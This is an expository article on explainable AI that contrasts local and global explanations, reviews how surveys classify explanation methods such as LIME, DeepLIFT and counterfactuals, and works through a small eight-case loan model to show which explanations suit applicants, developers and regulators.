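# Types of explanation for machine learning models, and when global explanations are useful

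## What an explanation of a model is, and who asks for one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that develops ways to make the behaviour of machine learning models understandable to people. Some of its methods produce local explanations, which account for a single output. A bank can use one to tell a refused loan applicant which fact in the application counted against them. Other methods produce global explanations, which describe how a model behaves or works over its whole range of inputs. The bank's risk department can use one to see how the scoring model treats applicants in general.

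### Models, features and black boxes

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. Suppose a lender has records of past loans, each listing facts about the borrower, such as income, age and address, and whether the borrower repaid on time. The lender wants to predict whether new applicants will repay on time. The model takes the facts about an applicant as input, and these inputs are called features.

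Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe how training produces a function from such records. The developers first choose a family of candidate functions and a measure of error. In a neural network, every function in the family is a web of simple computing units, and the functions differ only in their weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit's output feeds into the next. (In any kind of model, such adjustable numbers are called parameters.) A learning algorithm starts from initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on the past records. The developers then test the result on records they held back. If it does well, they put it to use, and if not, they change the settings and train again. The trained model is a function that takes a new applicant's features and returns an output, here an estimate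 of risk. Researchers call this output a prediction even when it isn't about the future, as when a model labels the animal in a photograph.

A prediction is usually only one part of a decision. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that organisations embed their models in larger systems, with rules that turn predictions into actions and sometimes with blacklists and whitelists. For example, somebody has to decide that a risk score of 0.794 is high enough for a refusal, and an explanation of the model alone will not cover that choice.

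A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot see or cannot understand. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, distinguishes models that are too complex for anyone to understand from models that are closed to outsiders because a company owns them. Its example of a closed model is a tool that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The documentation indicates that this model is not especially complex, but the public cannot inspect it. Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), adds a third source of opacity: most people lack the training to read code or statistics. Disclosure would address secrecy, and education could in principle address the lack of training, but neither helps much with the opacity that comes from the nature and scale of machine learning itself.

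That last kind of opacity is puzzling because nothing is hidden. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) notes that anyone with access to a deep neural network can inspect every weight, even if there are billions, and a computer can easily run the calculation. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) gives several reasons why the network is still opaque. The developers chose the architecture and the learning algorithm but not the weights, so they may not know what any given weight contributes. The weights also interact nonlinearly, so the effect of changing one depends on the values of many others. This makes it almost impossible to work out by inspection how a particular input becomes a particular output. The things worth knowing may not be found in individual weights at all, because many networks learn to represent abstract properties of their data, and these representations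 do not correspond neatly to single parameters.

Models other than neural networks can also be opaque. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) considers a strict test of transparency, which a model passes if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to produce the output. A short decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes/no questions ending in a prediction, passes easily. A model simple enough to be read this way is interpretable by design. But a very deep tree and a weighted sum of thousands of features both fail. Lipton argues that either could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even parameters that look readable can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

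Lipton argues that people want explanations, even of accurate models, when test accuracy does not capture everything they care about. In one case Lipton cites, researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The records showed the same pattern, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, so somebody had to find out what it had learned about asthma.

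### Who asks

Opacity depends on what a person does not know, so it differs from person to person. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to classify people by six roles in relation to a machine learning system: those who create it, operate it, make decisions with it, are affected by those decisions, have their data used to train it, or examine it from outside. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) instead lists developers, theorists, ethicists and users, and *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists developers, decision-makers and affected groups. The following list merges these classifications and gives one typical question for each group.

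| Who asks | A typical question |
|---|---|
| People affected by a decision | Why was I refused? |
| People who decide with a model's help | Should I rely on this output in the case in front of me? |
| Developers | Has the model learned something it should not have? |
| Scientists | What pattern in the world has the model picked up? |
| Auditors | Does the model treat one group of people worse than another? |
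| Regulators | Does the model, as this firm uses it, comply with the law? |

Affected people often have little technical knowledge and a lot at stake. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a description of the procedure actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data were used in the assessment and how. Disclosing the algorithm would not be enough, but the court thought it could be appropriate to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. *Information That Matters* (2024), which compiled a bank of questions from people without technical training, concludes that current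 explanations rarely meet the needs of those affected.

People who use a model to make decisions usually know the subject better than they know the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. If the doctor can see that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it, the doctor knows enough medicine to judge whether to trust it. In a bank, two people may share this role. In Zednik's example, the teller only needs to know what to enter, including the format of the date of birth, while the back-office employee who rules on the application needs to know that a score of 0.794 means a fairly high risk.

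Developers want explanations that help them find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. Explanations of its individual predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Developers may be the main audience for explanations of this kind. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of organisations that used explanation techniques, found that local explanations went mostly to engineers and data scientists checking models before release, and seldom to end users.

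Scientists study a model mainly to learn about the phenomenon it predicts. A model that predicts well may have picked up a regularity nobody had noticed, and a researcher who can extract it has a hypothesis to test. Lipton stresses that it is only a hypothesis, because models learn associations and an unobserved cause may produce both of the associated variables.

Auditors and regulators examine a model from outside, on behalf of others. In Zednik's loan example, they need to find out whether the model has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. They can sometimes do this without access to the model's internals. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) describes audits in which researchers give a system invented inputs or user accounts and study its outputs. The paper describes this approach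 as valuable but slow.

Some of these groups have conflicting interests. Tomsett and colleagues note that a loan applicant would like to know how to lower their risk score, while the lender may worry that applicants who know this will game the system.

### "Why was I refused?" and "How does this model decide?"

The refused applicant and the auditor may be looking at the same model, but they need different explanations. Telling an applicant that a low income was the reason for the refusal is useful, but it does not show how the model treats people with different debts or a longer history at the bank. An auditor who knows that income is the most important feature overall cannot infer that it was decisive for this applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model, and observe that features that matter globally may not matter in a given case,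 and vice versa.

An applicant's complaint about being denied credit can easily be heard as asking why they are not creditworthy. Neither kind of explanation answers that question, because it is about the applicant's life rather than the model. Martens and colleagues warn that the reasons for a model's decision can differ from the reasons a person is not creditworthy, because a model can predict accurately from features that merely accompany the real causes of default. For example, a postcode might stand in for a dozen facts about a household without causing anybody to miss a payment.

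LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, is a typical technique for local explanation. It makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model is typically a weighted sum of a few features. The feature weights show which features pushed the output up or down for inputs like the original, and they may not hold for other inputs.

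A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, ideally as small as possible, that would have made the model return a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant with an annual income of £30,000 who learns that the lender would have offered the loan if that income had been £45,000.

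### A loan model with eight cases

A very small model makes it possible to compare different kinds of explanation and check each against the truth. In this example, a lender's model takes three yes/no features of an applicant as input: high income (I), high debt (D) and new customer (N). Each feature is "yes" for half of all applicants and the three are independent, so each of the eight possible combinations accounts for one applicant in eight. The model approves existing customers with high income and new customers without high debt, and rejects everyone else.

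| High income (I) | High debt (D) | New customer (N) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| yes | no | no | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | refuse |

"Why was I refused?" is a question about one row of the table, while "How does this model decide?" is about all eight. The lender could answer the second question by printing the table, but a table for thirty yes/no features would have more than a billion rows.

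### A short history

People have wanted explanations from software for about as long as software has given advice. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, trace this to the expert systems of the late 1970s and 1980s, programs such as the medical adviser MYCIN that worked from rules written by people. When one of them, XPLAIN, requested a blood calcium level, the user could type "Why?" and read that the program was checking for a sensitivity before starting therapy. When doctors ranked fifteen abilities they wanted from a diagnostic system, explaining its decisions came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth. Neural networks had no written rules to translate, so in the 1990s researchers tried to extract some. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried a trained network and built a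 decision tree from its outputs. Mueller and colleagues nonetheless call the two decades from the early 1990s an "Explainability Winter", in which interest in explanation declined along with expert systems. Interest revived in the mid-2010s. LIME appeared in 2016, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA popularised the name XAI, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, started a long argument over whether people have a right to an explanation. Mueller and colleagues see two pressures behind the revival: people outside the laboratories could not tell how the new systems reached their results, and often the developers could not either.

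## How surveys classify explanation methods

Since the revival of the mid-2010s, researchers have published hundreds of explanation methods and many surveys that classify them. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) mentions six papers from 2021 alone that present some form of taxonomy. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) reviews more than 70 surveys, most of them from 2019 or later. A good classification would help people find the kind of method they need and see how two methods differ. This requires different surveys to classify the same method in the same way, but they often classify it differently.

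### Stage, applicability and scope

Three distinctions recur in nearly every survey, and Speith found no others that all the reviewed papers shared.

One way surveys classify methods is by the stage at which explanation comes in. A developer can build a model that is interpretable by design, or train any model and add a post-hoc explanation later. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe post-hoc methods as leaving the trained model unchanged and using an external program to explain or imitate it. Surveys usually count linear regression, decision trees, lists of rules and k-nearest neighbours, which labels a new case by a majority vote among the most similar known cases, as interpretable by design. Lipton warned that large versions of such models can be opaque, and Speith notes that these large versions may need a post-hoc explanation too.

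Schwalbe and Finzel describe two kinds of model that fall in between. A blended model has some readable parts and some opaque ones. A self-explaining model returns an explanation with each prediction, such as a sentence or a map of the parts of an image that mattered. Researchers also disagree about terminology. Burkart and Huber, whose survey Schwalbe and Finzel cite, call blended models "interpretable by design". Speith objects to another common name, "transparent", because it would also fit a neural network whose weights can be inspected.

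Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, argues that the stage axis is flawed. For a local method, "post-hoc" means after a prediction, while for a global method it means after training. It can also be hard to tell whether a method is post-hoc. For example, researchers sometimes train a small classifier, called a probe, to find out what information a network's internal representations contain. They normally do this after training the network, but they could also do it during the last round of the network's training. The ambiguity of "post-hoc" matters less than Søgaard suggests, because a survey can define the term as "for a model that has already been trained", which covers both local and global methods. Borderline cases like the probe are harder to resolve with a definition.

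Applicability concerns what a method needs from the model. A model-agnostic method, such as LIME, needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any kind of model. A model-specific method needs access to the internals of a particular kind of model. For example, many methods for neural networks use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Computing gradients requires the network's weights. Schwalbe and Finzel call this axis portability and add a hybrid class for methods that need some of a model's intermediate results but not its full architecture. Vilone and Longo apply the axis only to post-hoc methods. Each kind of model that is interpretable by design has to be interpreted in its own way, so almost every method based on such a model is already model-specific.

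Schwalbe and Finzel define the scope of an explanation as the range of inputs for which it holds, which is the neighbourhood of one or a few given inputs for a local explanation and all valid inputs for a global one. Some surveys place cohort explanations between the two. Speith points out that scope also matters for models that are interpretable by design, because a person can trace a single case through a decision tree that is too large to understand as a whole.

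### Output format and type of problem

Vilone and Longo examined more than 200 papers proposing new methods and added three criteria to stage and scope: output format, type of problem and type of input data. They distinguished five output formats.

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Numerical | A score for how sensitive the class "zebra" is to the presence of stripes |
| Rules | If the country is the USA and the age is between 29 and 37, then the salary is above $50,000 |
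| Textual | A sentence naming the eye colour and beak shape that identify a bird |
| Visual | A heat map colouring the parts of a photograph that most influenced the output |
| Mixed | A caption for a photograph together with a map of the areas behind it |

An explanation's format affects who can use it. Speith cites Vilone and Longo's view that numbers suit experts better than laypeople, and adds that text takes time to read, a drawback when someone has to decide quickly. In a later review, *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (2021), Vilone and Longo gave each format its own chapter and moved applicability to the subheadings.

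Schwalbe and Finzel separate the content of an explanation from its presentation, so calling an explanation "visual" describes only its presentation. For example, the importance of income, debt and customer history to a loan decision is content, which a lender can present as three numbers, a bar chart or a sentence.

The type of problem is usually classification, where the model picks a category, or regression, where it estimates a quantity. The loan model with eight cases is a classifier, while a model that estimated the lender's loss in euros would be a regression model. Some explanation methods handle only one type. For example, inductive logic programming learns logical rules from positive and negative examples, so it needs a yes/no output. Methods can also be limited by the type of input data. A method that hides patches of a photograph has to hide something else in text, such as words.

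### Four ways of building a taxonomy

Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found that their authors had built taxonomies in four different ways.

| Approach | What decides the category | Main categories | Whom it suits, according to Speith |
|---|---|---|---|
| By functioning (1 paper) | How the method gets information out of the model | Altering inputs; using the model's structure; combining other explanations | People who develop new methods |
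| By result (1 paper) | What the method produces | Feature importance; surrogate models; examples | People choosing a method for an application |
| Conceptual (5 papers) | The method's position on several separate dimensions | Stage; applicability; scope; others as needed | People who want a solid overview, including for interdisciplinary work |
| Mixed (4 papers) | Stage and applicability, then a mixture of criteria | Simplification; feature relevance; visual; local | Newcomers |

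A method's functioning (how it works) and its result (what it produces) do not determine each other, though they are easy to confuse. For example, a method that alters inputs may produce a surrogate model or a set of importance scores, and a surrogate model may come from altering inputs or from using the structure of the model being explained. Speith concludes that an adequate description of a method must include both its functioning and its result.

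The conceptual approach also has a weakness, because its core dimensions are technical and a psychologist may care more about whether people understand examples more easily than scores. The advice about who should read which taxonomy is Speith's own judgement, not the result of a study of readers. Speith recommends mixed taxonomies to newcomers because they combine the main distinctions and cover many methods, which is a little odd given the later warning that these taxonomies are highly misleading.

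### The same method under different labels

Speith looked up seven popular methods in five of the surveys. The table below shows how four surveys classified five of those methods. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both estimate how much each input feature contributed to a neural network's output. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, matters to a model's prediction of a class, such as zebras. A dash means that Speith lists no classification.

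| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance | Surrogate |
| Counterfactual explanations | – | Local | Example-based | – |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by altering inputs | Using the model's structure |
| Integrated Gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by gradients | Altering inputs |
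| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Combining other explanations |

The three labels for LIME are all correct. Consider an applicant to the lender with eight cases who has a low income, high debt and no history as a customer. The model refuses. A simplified version of LIME might try only the three copies of this application that differ in one feature. Raising the income changes nothing, and neither does turning the applicant into an existing customer, but without the high debt the model approves. If 1 stands for "yes" and "approve" and 0 for "no" and "refuse", one weighted sum fits all four results:

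output = 1 − high debt

This formula approximates the model near one applicant, so it is a surrogate model. It gives debt a weight of −1 and the other two features a weight of 0, so it also shows how important each feature is. "Simplification" is another name for the surrogate category. Speith thinks it is a poor name because readers may think someone simplified the original model.

Counterfactual explanations are also hard to classify. "Without high debt, you would have got the loan" is a local explanation because it concerns one applicant. It is also an explanation by example because it describes a second, imaginary applicant whom the model would approve. Belle and Papantonis list counterfactuals as local in their overview but discuss them in their section on simplification.

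Two surveys contradict each other on DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. McDermid and colleagues say that DeepLIFT works by altering inputs and Integrated Gradients does not, while Samek and Müller say the opposite. They may disagree because both methods use a second input as well as the network's internals, so a survey that allows only one label per method has to leave out part of how each works. Integrated Gradients takes a series of inputs on the path from a neutral reference input to the real one, computes the gradient at each, and averages the results. The gradients come from the model's structure, but the inputs along the path are altered. DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference input, and passes the differences back through the layers.

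Søgaard's review of ten taxonomies, which focused on methods for deep neural networks, produced a similar result. Six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and four of them were classified inconsistently. Most surveys called LIME local, but one called it both local and global. Søgaard objects that anyone can run a local method on many inputs and summarise the results, so being able to do this doesn't make a method global. Neither review covers enough methods to give an error rate for the field, but these are some of the best-known methods, so agreement about them should be comparatively easy.

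Mixed taxonomies add a problem that better knowledge of the methods would not fix. Their diagrams show "visual explanation" and "local explanation" side by side, as if a method had to be one or the other. But "visual" says what an explanation looks like and "local" says how much of the model's behaviour it covers, so all four combinations exist:

- A heat map of one photograph is local and visual.
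- A sentence telling an applicant that debt was decisive is local but not visual.
- A curve showing how a model's average output changes with income is global and visual.
- A printed list of rules that imitates the whole model is global but not visual.

Speith notes that some methods, including LIME, could go into all four categories at the bottom of a mixed taxonomy. Two of the mixed taxonomies also have no place for model-specific methods that are visual or local, such as a heat map computed from a neural network's gradients, which is both. Søgaard found the same kind of mistake in an influential 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues, which lists inspecting black boxes and explaining single outcomes as alternatives, although many methods explain a single outcome by inspecting a black box.

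### Attempts at repair

Speith proposes a combined taxonomy that keeps the dimensions apart and lets a method belong to several categories within one dimension. It takes the conceptual approach as its basis and adds functioning, result and output format. LIME then has a place on every axis. For the refused loan applicant it looks like this:

| Axis | Where LIME belongs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Post-hoc | The lender has already trained the model, and LIME leaves it unchanged |
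| Applicability | Model-agnostic | LIME needs only the model's outputs for the altered applications |
| Scope | Local | The formula holds for applications close to this one |
| Functioning | Altering inputs | LIME changes features and records what happens |
| Result | Surrogate model and feature relevance | The formula imitates the model, and its weights rank the features |
| Output format | Numerical, or visual if drawn | The weights can appear as numbers or as a bar chart |
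| Type of problem | Classification | The model approves or refuses |
| Input data | Tabular | The inputs are three facts about an applicant; LIME also works on text and images |

The surveys' different labels for LIME are now compatible, because a method can be both "visual" and "local", but the reader has to keep track of eight dimensions instead of a single diagram. Some differences also remain hidden. For example, counterfactual explanations and TCAV are both classified under feature relevance, although counterfactuals refer to the model's own input features and TCAV refers to concepts that the user defines. Speith suggests subcategories but admits that existing surveys agree even less at that level.

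Speith also proposes a searchable database of methods, classified along these dimensions. Users could filter by only the dimensions they care about, so having many dimensions would be less of a problem. However, somebody would have to classify hundreds of methods, and judging by past classifications, two people doing this would often disagree.

Sokol and Flach had already moved in this direction with fact sheets that, according to Speith, describe a method on more than 30 dimensions. The fact sheets add categories for cohort explanations and for methods that work for only one family of models. Speith objects that nobody can get an overview from so many dimensions, but concedes that Sokol and Flach intended a list of attributes, not a taxonomy. Fact sheets are useful for comparing two methods in detail, but they are a hard way to learn the field.

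Schwalbe and Finzel merged the terms of existing surveys into one hierarchy and illustrated it with more than 50 methods. The hierarchy follows the steps of building an explanation system: defining the problem, choosing the properties of the component that produces explanations, and choosing metrics to evaluate it. It is especially useful for translating between vocabularies. For example, a reader who finds a "pedagogical" method in an older paper can learn that the term means model-agnostic. But the hierarchy is deep, and a single method can appear in many parts of it. LIME appears under input data, portability, locality, object of explanation and output type. Schwalbe and Finzel call it a corner case because it both scores features and approximates the boundary between inputs that a model puts into different classes.

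*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presents a small decision tree for choosing among the eight explanation algorithms in AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), an open-source toolkit from IBM. The questions in the tree include whether the explanation should be static or respond to feedback, whether it is about the data or the model, and whether it covers one prediction or the whole model. Each path ends at a suitable algorithm, or at a question mark if the toolkit has none. For example, a bank executive who wants to know whether a model generally relies on sensible factors would answer "static", "model", "global", "post-hoc" and "surrogate".

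The tree is quick to use and shows where methods are missing, but it leaves out a lot. Arya and colleagues put LIME among local methods that explain by features, so a user would not learn from the tree that LIME builds a surrogate. They also say the executive could use an algorithm from the directly interpretable branch by training it on the complex model's predictions, so one algorithm can belong on two branches. The tree also has no question about access to the model's internals. The toolkit's programmers had to address this, so the software has separate classes for black-box and white-box methods. Speith's third proposal is a decision tree of this kind, in which similar questions may come up at several points and more than one path can lead to the same method. Speith would also draw separate trees for different fields, since some methods may be unsuitable where lives are at stake.

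In *GFGE* (General Framework for Generating Explanations), Zhong (2026) labels the steps by which a method produces an explanation, rather than giving the whole method one label. The framework has five roles: interpreting the data, reading the model, recording its outputs, doing further post-hoc analysis, and selecting and presenting the findings for a particular recipient. LIME fills every role except reading the model. Fitting its formula, for instance, counts as post-hoc analysis. The analyst also notes the source, assumptions and limitations of every claim.

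GFGE's classification works well for hybrid methods. Some programs first compute feature importance, then use it to decide which changes to try when searching for a counterfactual. The label "post-hoc" is correct for both steps but doesn't show that the second depends on the first. GFGE also distinguishes between rules that look identical. A rule from a surrogate tree only approximates the model, while a rule from a list that makes the predictions is part of the model.

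However, GFGE offers hardly any overview, because each method gets its own graph, which depends on the question and the audience. There is also little evidence for it. Zhong did all the coding alone, hand-picked the three methods for the main comparison with other frameworks, and reports no user study. The disagreements over LIME and DeepLIFT arose because different people classified the same method differently, so the most useful test would be whether independent coders produce the same graphs. Zhong proposes such a test but has not run it.

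### Language models on the old axes

Large language models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Recent surveys classify methods for explaining these models along the same axes as earlier surveys, with some changes.

Palikhe, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, sort methods first by the architecture of the model. Encoder-only models such as BERT use the context on both sides of a word, decoder-only models such as GPT-2 generate text from left to right, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 combine the two. A table then lists each method's access, scope and "integration". Access is the same as the applicability axis. External methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, while internal methods use its internals. Integration corresponds to stage, but its two values are "post-hoc" and "prompt-time",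 and no method in the table is classed as interpretable by design.

The prompt-time category covers methods that obtain an explanation through the prompt or as part of the model's answer. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This method doesn't fit well on the stage axis, because the model is too complex to read directly but the explanation isn't a separate addition either. Writing out the steps improves performance on complex tasks, so asking for the explanation can change the answer. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, classify chain-of-thought as a local explanation, but they doubt that it is always faithful. If a model writes that 10 apples minus 3 plus 5 makes 12, it may have done the arithmetic, or it may have matched a pattern from its training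 data. They also classify retrieval-augmented generation as a local explanation. A program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The documents let a reader check the answer's sources, but they don't show how the model used them.

Even the phrase "a single output" is ambiguous for a language model. Atakishiyev and colleagues formally define the output as the most probable next token, but a chain of thought is supposed to explain a whole answer, which may contain hundreds of tokens. The loan model avoids this problem because each of its outputs is one decision.

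Surveys disagree most about scope, or whether a method is local or global. Atakishiyev and colleagues treat "global" and "mechanistic" explanations of language models as one category, noting that the terms are sometimes used interchangeably. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify what the parts of a network do. One of its tools, an algorithm called ACDC, searches for the circuit, or group of connected components, that performs a given task. Atakishiyev and colleagues list ACDC under mechanistic interpretability, and therefore as global, while Palikhe and colleagues label it local. The labels are reversed for perturbed masking, a technique that hides one word of a sentence, then hides a second word as well, and measures how much the model's representation of the first word changes. Palikhe and colleagues call it global, and Atakishiyev and colleagues list it as local.

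Each label is defensible. Perturbed masking analyses one sentence at a time, but researchers use it to find out what a model has learned about grammar in general. A circuit typically explains how a model does one kind of task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received something. That is more than one output but much less than the whole model, so "cohort" would describe it better than "local" or "global". Treating "mechanistic" and "global" as synonyms also confuses how many inputs an explanation covers with whether it describes the model's internal parts. The eight-row table of the loan model covers every possible input, but it does not show how the model computes its decisions.

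## Choosing an explanation by question, recipient and purpose

Stage, applicability and scope describe methods, but people who want an explanation start from something they need to know. Emamirad, Omran and colleagues compared fifteen surveys in *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI* (2023) and found that only two considered end users' needs and background knowledge. Some researchers have therefore built taxonomies around what people need to know, usually expressed as a question.

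### Lists of questions

According to *Positive and Negative Explanations of Uncertain Reasoning* (2013), users of the expert system MYCIN could ask it two kinds of question: how it had established a conclusion, and why it was trying to establish a fact. MYCIN answered both from its record of the rules it had applied to that patient. Mueller and colleagues point out that these answers did not cover why a rule was correct, or the general strategy, such as gathering basic information before testing a specific hypothesis. The developers of NEOMYCIN, a successor designed for teaching, wrote out its strategies so that it could explain those too. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) warns that such explanations may contain too much detail for users. A strategy applies across patients, so a question about strategy is about the whole system.

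In MYCIN, "how" questions were about a single conclusion. Recent lists call these "why" questions and use "how" for questions about the way the system works in general. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) report in *Questioning the AI* that Lim and Dey crowdsourced questions about context-aware applications, which adapt to the user's circumstances. Their list includes why the system did something, why it did not do something else, how it works, and what it would do if something changed.

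Liao and colleagues adapted this list to machine learning. They identified the questions that existing methods can answer and added two: which changes would produce a different output, and which would leave it unchanged. Their question bank has nine categories. The table below applies these categories to the loan applicant with a low income, high debt and no history as a customer, whom the lender's model refuses.

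| Category | Question | Answer | About the whole model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model decide? | By income for existing customers, by debt for new ones | Yes |
| Why | Why did it refuse this applicant? | High debt | No |
| Why not | Why did it not approve this applicant, when it approved another new customer with a low income? | The other customer did not have high debt | No |
| How to be that | What change would lead to approval? | Removing the debt, or changing both income and customer status | No |
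| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the refusal? | Income or customer status, but not both | No |
| What if | What if this applicant had a high income? | The model would still refuse | No, unless the question is about applicants in general |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong, and for whom? | In the lender's test results | Yes |
| Data | What records did the lender train it on? | In the lender's documentation | Yes |
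| Output | What does the output cover, and how should staff use it? | In the lender's documentation | Yes |

Only a "how" question requires an account of how the model decides across all inputs. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) also counts information about performance and training data as global explanation, but a lender can report a model's accuracy without knowing how the model decides.

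Anyone who knows the model's full rule can answer the five questions about this applicant, but the answers for one applicant do not reveal the rule. In practice, an explanation of the whole model is often only an approximation. Liao and colleagues note that a decision tree imitating a model can answer "why" for some cases but may not hold for others.

They also interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM about what users ask. Of the 170 user questions collected, 124 fitted the nine categories. Designers often ranked "why" at the top. They associated "how" with people who worked in quality control, could adjust the model or its data, or had a background in AI or analytics. Many "how" questions were modest, such as whether the model used a certain feature. One designer could not imagine busy doctors stopping to read about the AI, but thought they would want some confirmation of how it makes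 decisions.

All this evidence is indirect, since it comes from designers at one company. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, a 2021 paper on a tool for predicting adverse events in healthcare, describes interviews with nine doctors and research nurses. It recommends asking users what questions they have, why they would ask them, and what a good answer would look like. The same question can serve different purposes, which may call for different answers.

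### The means-end account

*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) turns this observation into a general principle. The principle comes from means-end epistemology, a branch of philosophy that judges ways of forming beliefs by whether they serve a person's aims. Anyone choosing an explanation has to settle what to explain (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder) and why (the goal), which together define the end. They ought to use a method, which Buchholz calls an instrument, if and only if it furthers that end, so a method is suitable only relative to a topic, stakeholder and goal. Several methods may qualify, but the more precisely someone defines the end, the fewer remain.

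The choice of explanation depends on the topic as well as the stakeholder. Buchholz imagines a loan applicant with an interest in machine learning who asks both why the model refused the application and how the model works internally. These questions have different topics, so the applicant needs two different explanations.

The choice of explanation also depends on the recipient's goal. Buchholz argues that counterfactual explanations suit people who want to contest a decision, but not people who want to know how to get a better one next time. A counterfactual describes the model, and the model may not reflect how one change in a person's life causes others. In the refused applicant's case, the model would have approved the loan without the high debt. The applicant can use this to check whether the lender's record of the debt is correct, but paying off the debt may not lead to approval. Suppose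 the applicant opens an account with the lender and spends two years paying off the debt. The applicant is now an existing customer with a low income, and the model refuses again.

Here is how the account applies to three people interested in the loan model:

| Stakeholder | Topic | Goal | Suitable instrument | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | This refusal | To contest it | A counterfactual explanation | Without high debt, the model would have approved |
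| Developer | The model's behaviour on all inputs | To find faults before release | The full table, or an equivalent rule | The model ignores existing customers' debts and new customers' incomes |
| Regulator | The treatment of new and existing customers | To detect unequal treatment | A cohort explanation for each group | Income decides for one group, debt for the other |

The regulator's choice of explanation depends on the exact question. To find out whether the model approves new and existing customers equally often, the regulator only has to count outputs, which show that it approves half of each group. But the model still treats the two groups differently. Someone with a low income and no high debt gets the loan only as a new customer, while someone with a high income and high debt gets it only as an existing one. Developers' needs also depend on the question. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*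 (2024) suggests that they may prefer local explanations for debugging unusual cases and global ones for improving parts of a model.

Evidence is needed, beyond Buchholz's principle, to show whether a given method furthers a given goal. The principle also leaves out the drawbacks of providing explanations. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a European research centre on regulation, notes that explanations take up people's time and can push developers towards less accurate models. It concludes that a detailed explanation is justified when investigating a serious accident, but not for a Netflix recommendation.

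### What makes an explanation useful

This literature suggests that a useful explanation answers the question asked, is true enough for the decision at stake, is understandable to the recipient, and can change what the recipient does.

A correct explanation can fail because it doesn't answer the user's question. One designer whom Liao and colleagues interviewed complained that LIME could identify a garment's boot cut as the reason it would not sell, but could not show whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

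How accurate an explanation has to be depends on its use. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that approximate rules may be enough for predicting what a model will do, while diagnosing a fault may require a chain of causes. For example, the rule "refuse applicants with high debt and approve everyone else" matches the loan model in six of the eight cases. It is right about every new customer but wrong about half of the existing ones, so an adviser could rely on it only for new customers.

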